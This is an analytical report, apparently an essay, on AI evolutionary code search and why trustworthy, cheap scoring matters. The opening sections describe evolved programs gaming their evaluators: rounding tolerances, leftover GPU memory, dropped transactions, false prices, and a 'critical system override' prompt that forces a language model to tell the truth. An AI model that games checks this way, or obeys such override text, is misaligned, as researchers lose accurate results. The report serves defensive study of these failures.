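Evaluators for mathematical problems can also accept wrong answers. Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) describes a search for polygons in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. Because computers normally round numbers, the evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve passed this test by putting many of the vertices in almost the same place. If four points lie within 10⁻¹² of one another, their distances from any other point also agree to within 10⁻¹², so an evaluator with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ would treat those distances as equal.

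The goal in another problem, the moving sofa, is to find the largest flat shape that can be moved around a corner in a corridor. An evaluator that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments would let it pass through a wall between those moments. Tao and the other researchers therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. With this stricter score, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the optimal shape, Gerver's sofa, and found new designs for variants such as a three-dimensional sofa.

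Georgiev and colleagues also list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the loopholes. In one logic puzzle, the evolved program had to question a language model to find out which door hid a prize. A reader's comment under Tao's post quotes the winning question, in which the program declared a "critical system override" and ordered the model to tell the truth. The program got a perfect score without solving the puzzle as intended. An evaluator that relies on a language model's judgment may be open to the same trick.

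### Sakana AI's kernels

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system for writing GPU kernels. The company said its kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. It soon had to correct this claim. The Hackster.io article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reproduces a statement in which Sakana said the system had found a memory exploit that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. Sakana apologized and promised to revise the paper and its results.

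*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write kernels, explains a bug of this kind in KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana had used. The evaluator first ran a trusted reference program, which left the correct answer in the GPU's memory. The tested kernel then received the same memory for its output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass, because the reference program had already filled in the rest. A kernel that did nothing could also pass, and very quickly. The fix described in *Kevin* was to run the tested kernel first.

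Programs also exploited other loopholes. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, some called an existing library instead of doing the calculation themselves, and others included a new kernel but never used it. Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), reports fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times and introduces a stricter test. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) notes that excluding the tasks the follow-up lists as contaminated lowers the overall speed-up on 200 tasks from 3.13 times to 1.49 times. A real gain remained, but it was far smaller than the one first announced.

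A year later, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels for a comparison. For each problem, its reviewers had to check the kernels marked correct, from fastest to slowest, until they found one that did not cheat.

### How often does it happen?

The follow-up by Oved and colleagues gives some of the best figures. They checked the best program from up to 120 runs on each of five tasks, all using GPT-5 mini.

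| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Serving language models | answering 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Transaction scheduling | leaving out transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Copying data between clouds | delivering no data | 2 of 113 |
| Copying data between clouds | reporting a false price | 2 of 113 |
| Packing circles | nothing found | 0 of 120 |
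| Avoiding small triangles | nothing found | 0 of 120 |

The two tasks without exploits are geometry problems whose evaluators check the whole output. Exploit rates also depend on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 winning transaction schedulers left anything out.

Some circle-packing evaluators can be exploited, though. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), coding agents wrote programs to pack 26 circles into a square. A second agent flagged 7.8% of the programs as exploits in one setup and 16.6% in another. Without the second agent, the highest recorded scores exceeded 10 billion. The true record is about 2.636, and no packing can score above 2.88, because the circles would then have a larger total area than the square.

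All of the flagged programs came from the stronger of two models, GPT-5.2-Codex. None of the roughly 376 programs from the weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, were flagged, whereas a rate of 7.8% would have produced about 29. The reviewer was also GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, so it may have missed some exploits, but that model's runs without a reviewer had no impossible scores either. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. That is plausible, but two models tested on one problem are weak evidence for a general rule.

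*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who set up more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. It calls exploits of the evaluator a frequent failure but gives no rate. One participant said that often, when a run seemed to be going well, "it was cheating." Another participant's program defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

### Closing the gaps

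Exact arithmetic removes loopholes based on rounding and tolerance. Where exact calculation is impossible, interval arithmetic can track the range in which the true value must lie, and the evaluator can use the worst value in that range. Tao recommends both, but warns that designing such an evaluator takes real effort. Neither method helps when the evaluator is missing a rule, as in the transaction benchmark, which used whole numbers and had no rounding error.

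Held-out tests catch programs that fit only the search data or scored well by chance. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design monitors for a language model, and the evolved programs improved less on the test data than their search scores had suggested. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark with planted shortcuts, uses the gap between public and held-out scores to tell whether a gain is real. But a held-out test can't reveal a missing check if it uses the same evaluator. The program that scheduled one transaction out of 100 would do the same on a new workload and get a high score again. And if researchers keep adjusting the search after looking at the held-out results, those results gradually become part of the search.

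*Independent code* can catch a missing check, provided that it really is independent. On the task of copying data between clouds, the simulator calculated the price of a plan from network data that the candidate had submitted. Some candidates submitted data that made their plans look far cheaper than they were. Running those programs again gave the same false price. Oved and colleagues could find the fault only by comparing the submitted network with the original one. A second evaluator should therefore calculate as much as possible from the original problem rather than rely on what the candidate submits.

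*Restricting the evolved code* protects the evaluator only if the system enforces the restriction. In the search for memory rules, OpenEvolve let the language model edit code that was supposed to be locked, and the researchers had to discard the resulting high score. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* tells AlphaEvolve users to confirm that nothing outside the marked block has changed, to forbid certain commands and to keep the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see. It also suggests checking for programs that finish in microseconds, which have probably stored the answer. Even an enforced restriction doesn't help if the permitted code can return an invalid answer that the evaluator accepts, as the programs that kept every token did.

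A newer approach is to attack the evaluator before using it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents BenchJack, which looks for exploitable flaws in a benchmark and repairs them. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) alternates between breaking an evaluator and fixing it. These systems can repair only the flaws they find. AlphaEvolve's interface includes an agent that warns users about known types of exploit during setup. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that this agent helped, but that new exploits still commonly appeared during the search.

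A reviewing agent can inspect candidates during the run, as in the circle-packing study, but it uses part of the budget. With the weaker model, which produced no known exploits, the best score was 2.627 with a reviewer and 2.636 without one. With the stronger model, discarding every score above 3 worked as well as the reviewer. This filter takes little compute, but it catches only absurd scores, so an exploit that scored 2.64 would pass.

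*Formal verification* gives the strongest guarantee, but it can't check that people wrote down the right statement. A formal proof that a scheduler always returns a permutation of its own list would be correct but useless. Formal verification is also often infeasible. Georgiev and colleagues could formalize their three-dimensional Kakeya result because the proof was elementary and Lean's library already contained the necessary mathematics.

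Human review works well for a short formula like the one Google adopted for Borg, but AlphaEvolve's programs can run to more than 1,000 lines. The mathematicians in the user study mostly looked at score charts, pictures and the constructions themselves. This is enough to catch points placed on top of one another, but probably not a small error in a price calculation.

### Rules of evidence

None of these defences is enough alone, so a claimed discovery needs a combination of them. In *EPOCH*, Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) propose choosing that combination before the search starts. A "task contract" states what the search may change, which checks apply and how much can be claimed for the result. The system must also explain why each candidate should work and what observation would prove that explanation wrong.

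A check can pass, fail or remain unresolved. If the machine needed for a check is unavailable, the check remains unresolved, and the system doesn't accept the candidate until someone has run it. At the end, the system freezes the chosen candidate and tests it again in a clean environment, without using the result to continue the search.

The claim must also match the evidence. In one of EPOCH's results, a circuit for part of the AES encryption standard needs 9,234 T gates, a resource-intensive operation on quantum computers, instead of 10,746. The researchers checked all 256 possible inputs, which establishes that the circuit is correct but not that it is the smallest possible. The contract therefore allows only the claim that it is correct.

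For mathematical results, Guo and colleagues also test the verifier by damaging a correct result, for example by changing one coefficient, and requiring the verifier to reject it. This test takes little effort and would have exposed the flaw in the transaction benchmark, where the evaluator would accept what was left of a complete schedule after 99 transactions had been deleted.

EPOCH's results show why the final test matters. On 12 programming tasks, its average score during development was 0.12 higher than AdaEvolve's. On new inputs for seven of those tasks, its average lead was 0.04. On one of the seven, a matrix factorization problem, EPOCH led during development but scored 0.27 lower than AdaEvolve on the new inputs. The two averages cover different sets of programs, so they aren't strictly comparable. Guo and colleagues accept that the system can't make up for a faulty checker. If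 the checker is faulty, a pass only shows that the candidate followed the contract.

### Which published results are exposed?

The mathematical records are the safest from evaluator errors, because people can check the final object, such as the method with 48 multiplications, separately from the search. Errors are more likely to go unnoticed in results that depend on a simulator or timing measurements.

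| Published result | What supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cap sets, kissing arrangements, matrix multiplication methods | exact checks or short proofs that anyone can repeat | very little |
| Three-dimensional Kakeya construction | formal proof in Lean | the match between the formal statement and the problem |
| Bounds that rely on continuous functions or shapes | exact or worst-case calculation | gaps between sampled points, if the calculation is not strict |
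| Borg scheduling rule | simulator, newer workloads and fleet measurements | the size of the gain |
| Gemini matrix multiplication kernel | timings on real chips, with the arithmetic left unchanged | the speed-up on new matrix shapes |
| AlphaEvolve's attention kernel | random tests and expert review | rare inputs |
| Circuits tested only on sample inputs | simulation | wrong outputs on other inputs |
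| Cloud scheduling and cache policies | simulators and recorded workloads | missing checks and differences from real systems |
| Rankings of search strategies | benchmark scores | missing checks and luck |

Rankings of search strategies are probably the results most exposed to evaluator errors. A mathematician who announces a larger cap set has to show it, but papers that compare search strategies often report only scores. Three of the five tasks that Oved and colleagues audited accepted invalid programs, and other papers have used the same tasks to rank strategies. To confirm those rankings, researchers would need to rerun the winning programs with the missing checks added.

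Google's infrastructure results are harder to classify. Running the Borg scheduling rule on real machines would have shown whether it dropped jobs, but it might not have exposed an error that added a few tenths of a percentage point to the 0.7% gain. Nobody outside Google can check for such an error.

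## Why did cheap, fast and trustworthy scoring matter so much?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote in 2023 that FunSearch worked best on problems with three features: an efficient evaluator, a graded score that shows how much better one candidate is than another, and a part of the program that people can isolate for the search to evolve. Their example of a graded score comes from MAX-SAT, where the aim is to satisfy as many logical conditions as possible and the score is the number satisfied. They didn't list trustworthiness, perhaps because exact checks in combinatorics already ensure it.

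AlphaEvolve can edit whole files, so it depends much less on an isolated part of the code, but it still can't work without an evaluator. Novikov and colleagues call automated scoring both a key advantage and a limitation, because it rules out tasks that require manual experiments.

### How many trials fit in a day

FunSearch typically ran 150 evaluators at once. The table shows what 150 evaluators can do if scoring one candidate takes a second, 20 minutes (roughly FunSearch's limit) or three months, as a physical test might. The last column shows how long it would take to make 15 improvements, each building on the one before, which is how many went into one of AlphaEvolve's optimizers for matrix multiplication.

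| Time per score | Trials with 150 evaluators | Time for a million trials | Time for 15 successive steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 13 million a day | under 2 hours | 15 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 10,800 a day | 3 months | 5 hours |
| 3 months | 600 a year | about 1,700 years | almost 4 years |

More evaluators would shorten the time for a million trials but not the time in the last column, because each step has to wait for the previous step's score. Novikov and colleagues also point out that slow evaluations leave time for fewer consecutive changes, unless the work within each evaluation can run in parallel.

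A stronger language model reduces the number of evaluations needed. AlphaEvolve uses thousands of samples, whereas FunSearch used about a million. But even 5,000 three-month tests would occupy 150 test rigs for more than eight years. The total cost also depends on the cost of each evaluation, so a million evaluations cost $1,000 at a tenth of a cent each, but $1 billion at $1,000 each.

### How many successes are false

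Suppose that 10 of a million candidates are real improvements, and that the evaluator accepts all 10 but also wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 of the others. It then accepts about 1,000 false successes, so about 99% of the accepted candidates are false. Although the evaluator is right 99.9% of the time, its acceptance alone is very weak evidence that a candidate is a real improvement.

In general, if a fraction g of the candidates is good and the evaluator wrongly accepts a fraction e of the bad ones, the share of accepted candidates that are good is

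g / (g + e(1 − g))

In this example, e would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half of the accepted candidates to be real. A person could instead recheck all 1,010 accepted candidates, which would take about six months of full-time work at an hour each. A second automatic check with the same error rate would leave about one false success alongside the ten real ones, if its errors were independent of the first check's.

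The calculation treats errors as accidents, so it is probably too optimistic for an evolutionary search, which copies evaluator exploits into later candidates.

The quality of the candidates matters as much as the evaluator's error rate. If 1 candidate in 10 is good instead of 1 in 100,000, only about 1% of the candidates that pass the same evaluator are false successes. A language model that proposes better candidates can therefore partly make up for a less reliable evaluator.

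### Small steps or one leap

A graded score let FunSearch work toward its set of 3,003 patterns gradually. An evaluator that recognized only complete sets would have given every earlier candidate the same score, so the search would have had no basis for choosing which ones to improve.

To simplify, suppose that a discovery takes ten correct steps and the model has the same chance of getting each one right. A graded score lets the search keep each correct step before trying the next, whereas with a pass-or-fail score the model has to get all ten right in the same attempt.

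| Chance of getting a step right | Average attempts, credit for each step | Average attempts, pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 100 billion billion |
| 1 in 2 | 20 | about 1,000 |
| 9 in 10 | 11 | about 3 |

At 13 million trials a day, the top right figure would take about 21 billion years. A graded score therefore makes an otherwise impossible search short for a weak model. It makes little difference for a strong model, although each pass-or-fail attempt takes more work because it contains all ten steps.

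Real steps are rarely independent, and some good ideas lower the score before they raise it. Still, the table suggests that the need for a graded score depends on the model as well as the problem.

### One field, with and without a score

Two Anthropic papers from August 2026 allow a rough comparison within AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten measurable faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results, so the setup resembled evolutionary code search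 with a leaderboard in place of the population.

The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. On all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method also beat the best human idea on each. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upward. The result may be better evidence for the value of feedback than for the quality of the agents' ideas. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea, and starting them from a human idea made no clear difference to their final results.

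Trustworthy scoring mattered here too. When Chen and colleagues had the agents optimize a single benchmark instead of several, the result didn't generalize. The monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score through random variation.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested models on a task that has no such score, judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better. The reference answers for the 92 pairs are the opinions of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, and every other model was statistically indistinguishable from chance. More thinking time raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved with more time in both formats of the test. Some models' stated preferences also shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals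 was reversed.

People weren't reliable judges either. Baig and colleagues estimate that experts would match the reference answers 77% of the time, but only after heavy filtering. Before the researchers discussed their ratings, they agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Neither models nor people, then, are trustworthy evaluators of untested proposals, and a search that used such ratings as its score would mostly select for noise.

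The two studies set different tasks, which limits the comparison. Chen and colleagues' agents could test their ideas, while Baig and colleagues' models had to predict other people's opinions, and a model might be bad at that and still propose good research. But Chen and colleagues expect the same limits in their own approach. An agent has nothing to optimize if a fault has no benchmark, and progress slows if a fault appears only after days of work.

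### Other reasons these fields did well

None of this proves that good scoring caused the successes. Novikov and colleagues say they concentrated on mathematics, computer science and system optimization because problems there can usually be scored automatically. The method can't run without an evaluator, so every success necessarily had one. The pattern would look the same if these fields were also easier for some unrelated reason.

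Success in these fields is also easier to see. Anyone can check a larger cap set in seconds, whereas economists might argue for a decade over whether a new theory of inflation is better. But failures are easy to miss. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in the summer of 2026, Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

A third explanation is that nobody had tried very hard before. This seems right for some of the records, such as the kissing number in eleven dimensions, where the discoverer of the old bound thought it weak. It would also explain why an AlphaEvolve-based search improved cache policies far more on Google's own workloads than on a much-studied benchmark. It fits less well with Google's scheduler and matrix multiplication kernel, which experts had long worked on. Problems whose solutions take little compute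 to score should also have attracted earlier optimization programs, and many did. Lack of effort therefore explains the size of some gains better than why there were gains at all.

The most serious rival explanation is that language models know code and mathematics best. An evaluator alone is not enough. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) selected 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check automatically. The models were tested without an evolutionary loop, and most scored under 10%. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new solutions.

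The effects of a model's knowledge and of scoring are hard to separate, because a computer that can grade answers can also help to train a model. Meta already trains small models this way, rewarding them for the measured speed of the kernels they write. A model's skill at code may therefore come partly from cheap scoring during its training. The comparison within AI safety research partly avoids this problem because both studies concern the same field, but one loose comparison can't settle the question.

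### Proofs without a graded score

Theorem proving is a better test. Romera-Paredes and colleagues left it out of FunSearch's scope because it lacks a graded score, and they noted that language models searching for formal proofs still lagged behind human knowledge. If graded scoring were essential, AI should have continued to struggle with proofs.

Scoring of this kind did not matter so much. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers, all produced by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of these problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a search for a single object could in principle have found. Most of the others are general proofs.

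Some of the problems are famous. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Another gives an upper bound of 9/4 on the exponent of matrix multiplication. A third proves part of what the Riemann hypothesis implies about prime numbers. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* the announcement of a Lean proof of the hypothesis itself, obtained with Claude.

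OpenAI's accounts of this work describe no graded evaluator. For the ten results from the summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model formalized each argument in Lean afterward. For the October release, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which is too short for a million scored attempts. The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis didn't come from the standard procedure and probably took far longer.

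This fits the lower rows of the table of ten steps, where a model that usually gets each step right can succeed with only pass-or-fail feedback. But graded feedback may still have been present in a less visible form. A model that reasons for hours can judge its own partial arguments and drop the weak ones, which partly substitutes for a score but is less reliable. OpenAI may also have used automatic scores in training. What it published with the October release covers the number of attempts, the computing used and summaries of the reasoning behind ten results, but not how it trained the model.

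The release doesn't weaken the other explanations either. Models still have extensive knowledge of mathematics, and success in it is still easy to see.

### A check at the end instead of a million along the way

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported results on about 9% of them. At that rate, false results are much less of a problem than in the example with ten good candidates in a million, but a good check is still needed. Suppose the model had produced a plausible-looking proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems it failed to solve. A check that wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 of these proofs would let through about four, while a reviewer who wrongly accepted 1 in 10 would let through about 360, almost as many as the real results.

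Events earlier in the year show why a model's own confidence isn't enough. In February OpenAI tried all ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Experts found an error in one attempt that OpenAI had been confident about. After the experts' feedback, OpenAI thought that at least five of its attempts were likely correct, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Expert reviewers can manage ten proofs, but they can't quickly check hundreds of papers across most of mathematics.

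About 42% of the October results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the rest "could have issues", and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats the warning above its list of the computer science papers. Within days OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a shared sign error and repaired 14 others. None of the three had Lean code, but this is only weak evidence for formal checking. If errors fell on papers at random, three faulty papers would all lack Lean code about one time in five, and these three hardly count as separate cases because they had the same error.

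The Lean proofs need checking too, mostly to see whether they prove the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, counts about 38 of 290 formalized results in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, for example, the code proves a corollary. The post also gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that statement, but it could accept a proof of a theorem that a harmless-looking slip had made easier.

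A check on a finished proof can be slow and expensive because it has to run only once. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and the Xena post reports that its author couldn't compile the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. An evaluator that needed this much computing power would be unworkable inside FunSearch's loop.

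The argument for trustworthy checking has therefore held up best, although in mathematics the check can now come at the end. Speed and low cost matter less when a strong model needs few attempts. The graded score looks more like a substitute for a model's ability to take many correct steps on its own, and the strongest models seem not to need it when the goal is a proof.

Unlike a proof, which is finished once it is correct, many goals, such as a good scheduling rule or a fast kernel, can nearly always be met a little better, and no theorem establishes how good the best solution would be on Google's actual jobs or chips. For these problems, the graded score measures what people want as well as guiding the search, so candidates will still have to be scored however good the model gets.

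## Which technologies can a computer score quickly?

How quickly a computer can score a candidate depends less on the field than on what the score is based on. In chip lithography, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon, an evaluator looking for a faster simulation of the printing only has to time the program and check that its answers haven't changed. To look for a better printed pattern, it has to rely on the simulation, which is only approximately right.

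The table sorts technologies by what their scores are based on. The times and costs are rough estimates for computing alone, and large problems can exceed them.

| Technology | What the score rests on | Time per score | Cost per score | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers | exact check or proof | seconds to hours | cents to dollars | programs too large to prove equivalent |
| Logic circuits | exact check or proof | minutes to hours | cents to dollars, plus tool licenses | estimates of area and power |
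| Cryptographic proofs | exact check or proof | seconds to hours | cents to dollars | proving the wrong statement |
| Quantum circuits | exact check or proof | seconds to hours | cents to dollars | hardware that differs from the cost model |
| Software speed | measurement on the running system | seconds to minutes | cents | timing noise and untested inputs |
| Job scheduling | simulator confirmed by use | seconds to minutes | cents | changes in the mix of jobs |
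| Routing | simulator confirmed by use | under a second to minutes | cents or less | traffic and late orders |
| Power flow | approximate simulator | under a second to minutes | cents or less | wrong forecasts and sudden failures |
| Lithography | approximate simulator | seconds for a small patch, days for a chip | cents to thousands of dollars | chemistry of the light-sensitive coating |
| Optics | approximate simulator | seconds to hours | cents to dollars | imperfect manufacturing |
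| Aerodynamics | approximate simulator | minutes to days | cents to thousands of dollars | turbulence |
| Plasma | approximate simulator | minutes to weeks | cents to many thousands of dollars | turbulence and simplified physics |
| DNA-sequencing correction | recorded data with known answers | minutes to hours | cents to dollars | new samples unlike the test data |

Even an exact score can take hours to compute. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization* (2026) describes a search for programs that simplify quantum circuits. The search ran candidate programs in parallel on 12 processor cores and allowed each one up to three hours on the largest circuit.

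### Placements that could go either way

A computer can score compilers using both exact checks and measurements. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve had provided insights for compiler strategies that cut the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. A computer can count the bytes exactly, and for a short piece of code it can often prove that the smaller version gives the same results. For a large program it usually has to rely on tests, and if the aim is speed, it has to time the program.

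Routing belongs with scheduling because companies travel their routes every day and can compare the plan with what happened. A computer can calculate the length of a route exactly by adding up distances, but a company wants to save fuel and working hours, which also depend on traffic, loading times and orders that arrive late. A simulator that predicts one company's routes well is still untested for another's, just as Google's simulator for Borg wouldn't necessarily suit a different data center.

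Power flow is the hardest to place. It could go next to scheduling, because engineers know the equations for electricity in a grid very well, a computer can check whether a proposed solution satisfies them, and grid operators routinely use such calculations. But the calculation assumes a steady state and a known demand, while the most damaging events on a real grid are sudden failures, which is a reason to place it more cautiously. Kohli and Vahdat, in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*, say only that AlphaEvolve showed the potential to stabilize grids "in simulations".

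Approximate simulators vary a lot in accuracy. The equations for light passing through a lens are very accurate, so most of the error comes from manufacturing. Simulators predict smooth airflow over a wing fairly well, but near a stall the flow breaks up into eddies too small to simulate one by one. The plasma in a fusion reactor is also hard to simulate, because it combines turbulence with electric and magnetic forces. An evolutionary search tends to exploit simulator errors, so its best design needs a physical test even if it has passed many simulated ones.

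Correcting DNA-sequencing errors belongs in a separate group because its evaluator compares a program's output with answers that people have already established by other means. The comparison is fast and takes little compute, but somebody had to collect the answers first.

### What the reported gains measured

Google has reported gains in several of these fields. Google and its customers are the only sources for the figures in this table.

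| Application | What the figure measures | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Power grids | how often a model finds a solution that obeys the grid's limits | from 14% to over 88% |
| DNA sequencing, with PacBio | errors in detecting genetic variants | 30% fewer |
| Lithography, at Substrate | running speed of the simulation | a "multi-fold" increase |
| Molecular force fields, at Schrödinger | speed of training and using the model | about 4 times faster |
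| Routes, at FM Logistic | routing efficiency | 10.4% better |
| Natural disasters | accuracy of risk predictions in 20 categories | 5% higher |

The power-grid problem is to decide how much each power plant should produce, as cheaply as possible, without overloading a line or letting the voltage go out of range. If a city needs 100 megawatts and the line from the cheap plant can carry only 60, a plan that takes 70 from that plant is infeasible, however little it costs. Google had trained a neural network to propose solutions quickly, but 86% of its proposals broke some limit and needed repair. After AlphaEvolve improved the network, fewer than 12% did. These percentages don't measure whether the feasible plans were also cheap, or how they would work on a live grid.

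AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects the errors DNA sequencing machines make. The change reduced errors in detecting variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence, by 30%. To count these errors, researchers need DNA whose true variants they already know. Novikov and colleagues don't give the original number of errors, so the percentage doesn't show how many were eliminated. A manager at PacBio, which makes the sequencing machines, said that the higher accuracy might help researchers discover mutations that cause disease, but the 30% doesn't measure such discoveries.

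The lithography and force-field results are gains in software speed, although they come from chip manufacturing and chemistry. A force field is a model of the forces between atoms. Schrödinger, a scientific software company, trains neural networks on quantum calculations to predict those forces. One slow part was the Ewald sum, which adds up long-range electric forces. The evolved program replaced simple loops with multiplications of many matrices at once (Sanu and Nawalgaria, 2026, *How Schrödinger sped up molecular discovery by 4x with Alphaevolve*).

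The evaluator ran correctness tests, including tests on disordered water, and then scored speed as the inverse of running time. The score rose from 7.9 to nearly 30, a factor of about 3.8. At first, only 40 of 5,000 programs (0.8%) were both correct and faster than the original, but after the change more than 60% were.

The reported fourfold speed-up of training looks high for this change alone, since training involves other work too. Schrödinger had identified another bottleneck, the search for each atom's neighbors, and an improvement there might explain the difference. The correctness tests matter more here than the accuracy of the chemistry, because a faster program that gives the same answers as the old one models real molecules equally well.

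FM Logistic's 10.4% improvement is relative to a solution that people had already heavily optimized, and it saves more than 15,000 kilometers a year. If both figures describe the same routes, those routes totaled about 144,000 kilometers a year before the change. The saving is therefore useful but comes from a fairly small operation, whereas Google's is a fraction of a percent of all its computers.

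### Quantum circuits that ordinary computers can test

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. An ordinary computer generally needs 2ⁿ numbers to describe the state of n qubits. For 50 qubits that is about a million billion numbers, or 18 petabytes at 16 bytes each, and each additional qubit doubles that. An evaluator therefore can't score a large quantum program by running it on an ordinary computer, and existing quantum computers are too small and error-prone to run it.

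One way around this is to search only among circuits that are easy to simulate. Some quantum circuits use little more than reversible logic, so they turn each string of 0s and 1s into a single string, perhaps with a changed sign. An ordinary computer can follow one string through such a circuit without storing the whole quantum state.

Researchers at Harvard and Anthropic built an evolutionary code search for circuits of this type. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude eight tasks from chemistry, optimization, physics and number theory. On seven of them, the search reduced the number of both qubits and Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive operation that flips one bit if two others are both 1. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) reports that some of the improvements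 were tenfold or more.

On the eighth task, the search found a new design for modular inversion. The inverse of 3 modulo 7, for example, is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. An ordinary program can overwrite its intermediate results, but a quantum circuit has to undo them, so it normally records every choice it makes. *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how the new circuit saves space by computing some of those choices from the remaining numbers.

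According to the same report, the evaluator runs each circuit on a sample of inputs and checks the output, the sign and whether the workspace is clean. A sample can miss rare failures. If a circuit fails on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have only a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, and a 95% chance takes about three million tests. For some of the tasks, the user can tolerate a few failures, and Gu and colleagues point out that circuits can save resources by leaving out the parts that only rare inputs need.

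Ordinary computers can also efficiently simulate Clifford circuits, which are important for correcting errors in quantum computers. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) describes an evolutionary search over Python programs that generate such circuits. All the circuits the search found met the paper's criterion for fault tolerance, and several matched or beat existing benchmarks.

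### Evolved circuits on the Willow chip

Google has run circuits optimized by AlphaEvolve on Willow, its superconducting quantum chip. In *Quantum computation of molecular geometry via many-body nuclear spin echoes*, Zhang, Cortiñas and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the shapes of molecules with nuclear magnetic resonance, in which atomic nuclei act as tiny magnets. They let a signal spread from one nucleus, disturbed some distant ones, reversed the spread and measured how much of the signal came back.

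The returning signal depends on the distances between the atoms. To infer those distances, the researchers had to simulate the experiment for many possible shapes of the molecule and find the one that best fitted the signal. On ordinary computers, the computation needed for this simulation grows exponentially with the size of the molecule, so they also tried it on Willow.

A quantum chip approximates the continuous motion of the nuclei with a sequence of short steps. Too few steps make the approximation poor, but each extra step adds hardware noise. AlphaEvolve looked for better sequences for one of the two molecules in the experiment. Novikov and colleagues say that its circuits had a tenth the error of conventionally optimized ones, though only Google has reported this figure.

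This doesn't make the final answer ten times as accurate. For toluene, the other molecule, Zhang and colleagues used a standard approximation and found a total error of 0.058. The approximation contributed 0.035 and the hardware contributed 0.050, which would have remained even with a perfect sequence of steps. (Such errors add roughly as squares.)

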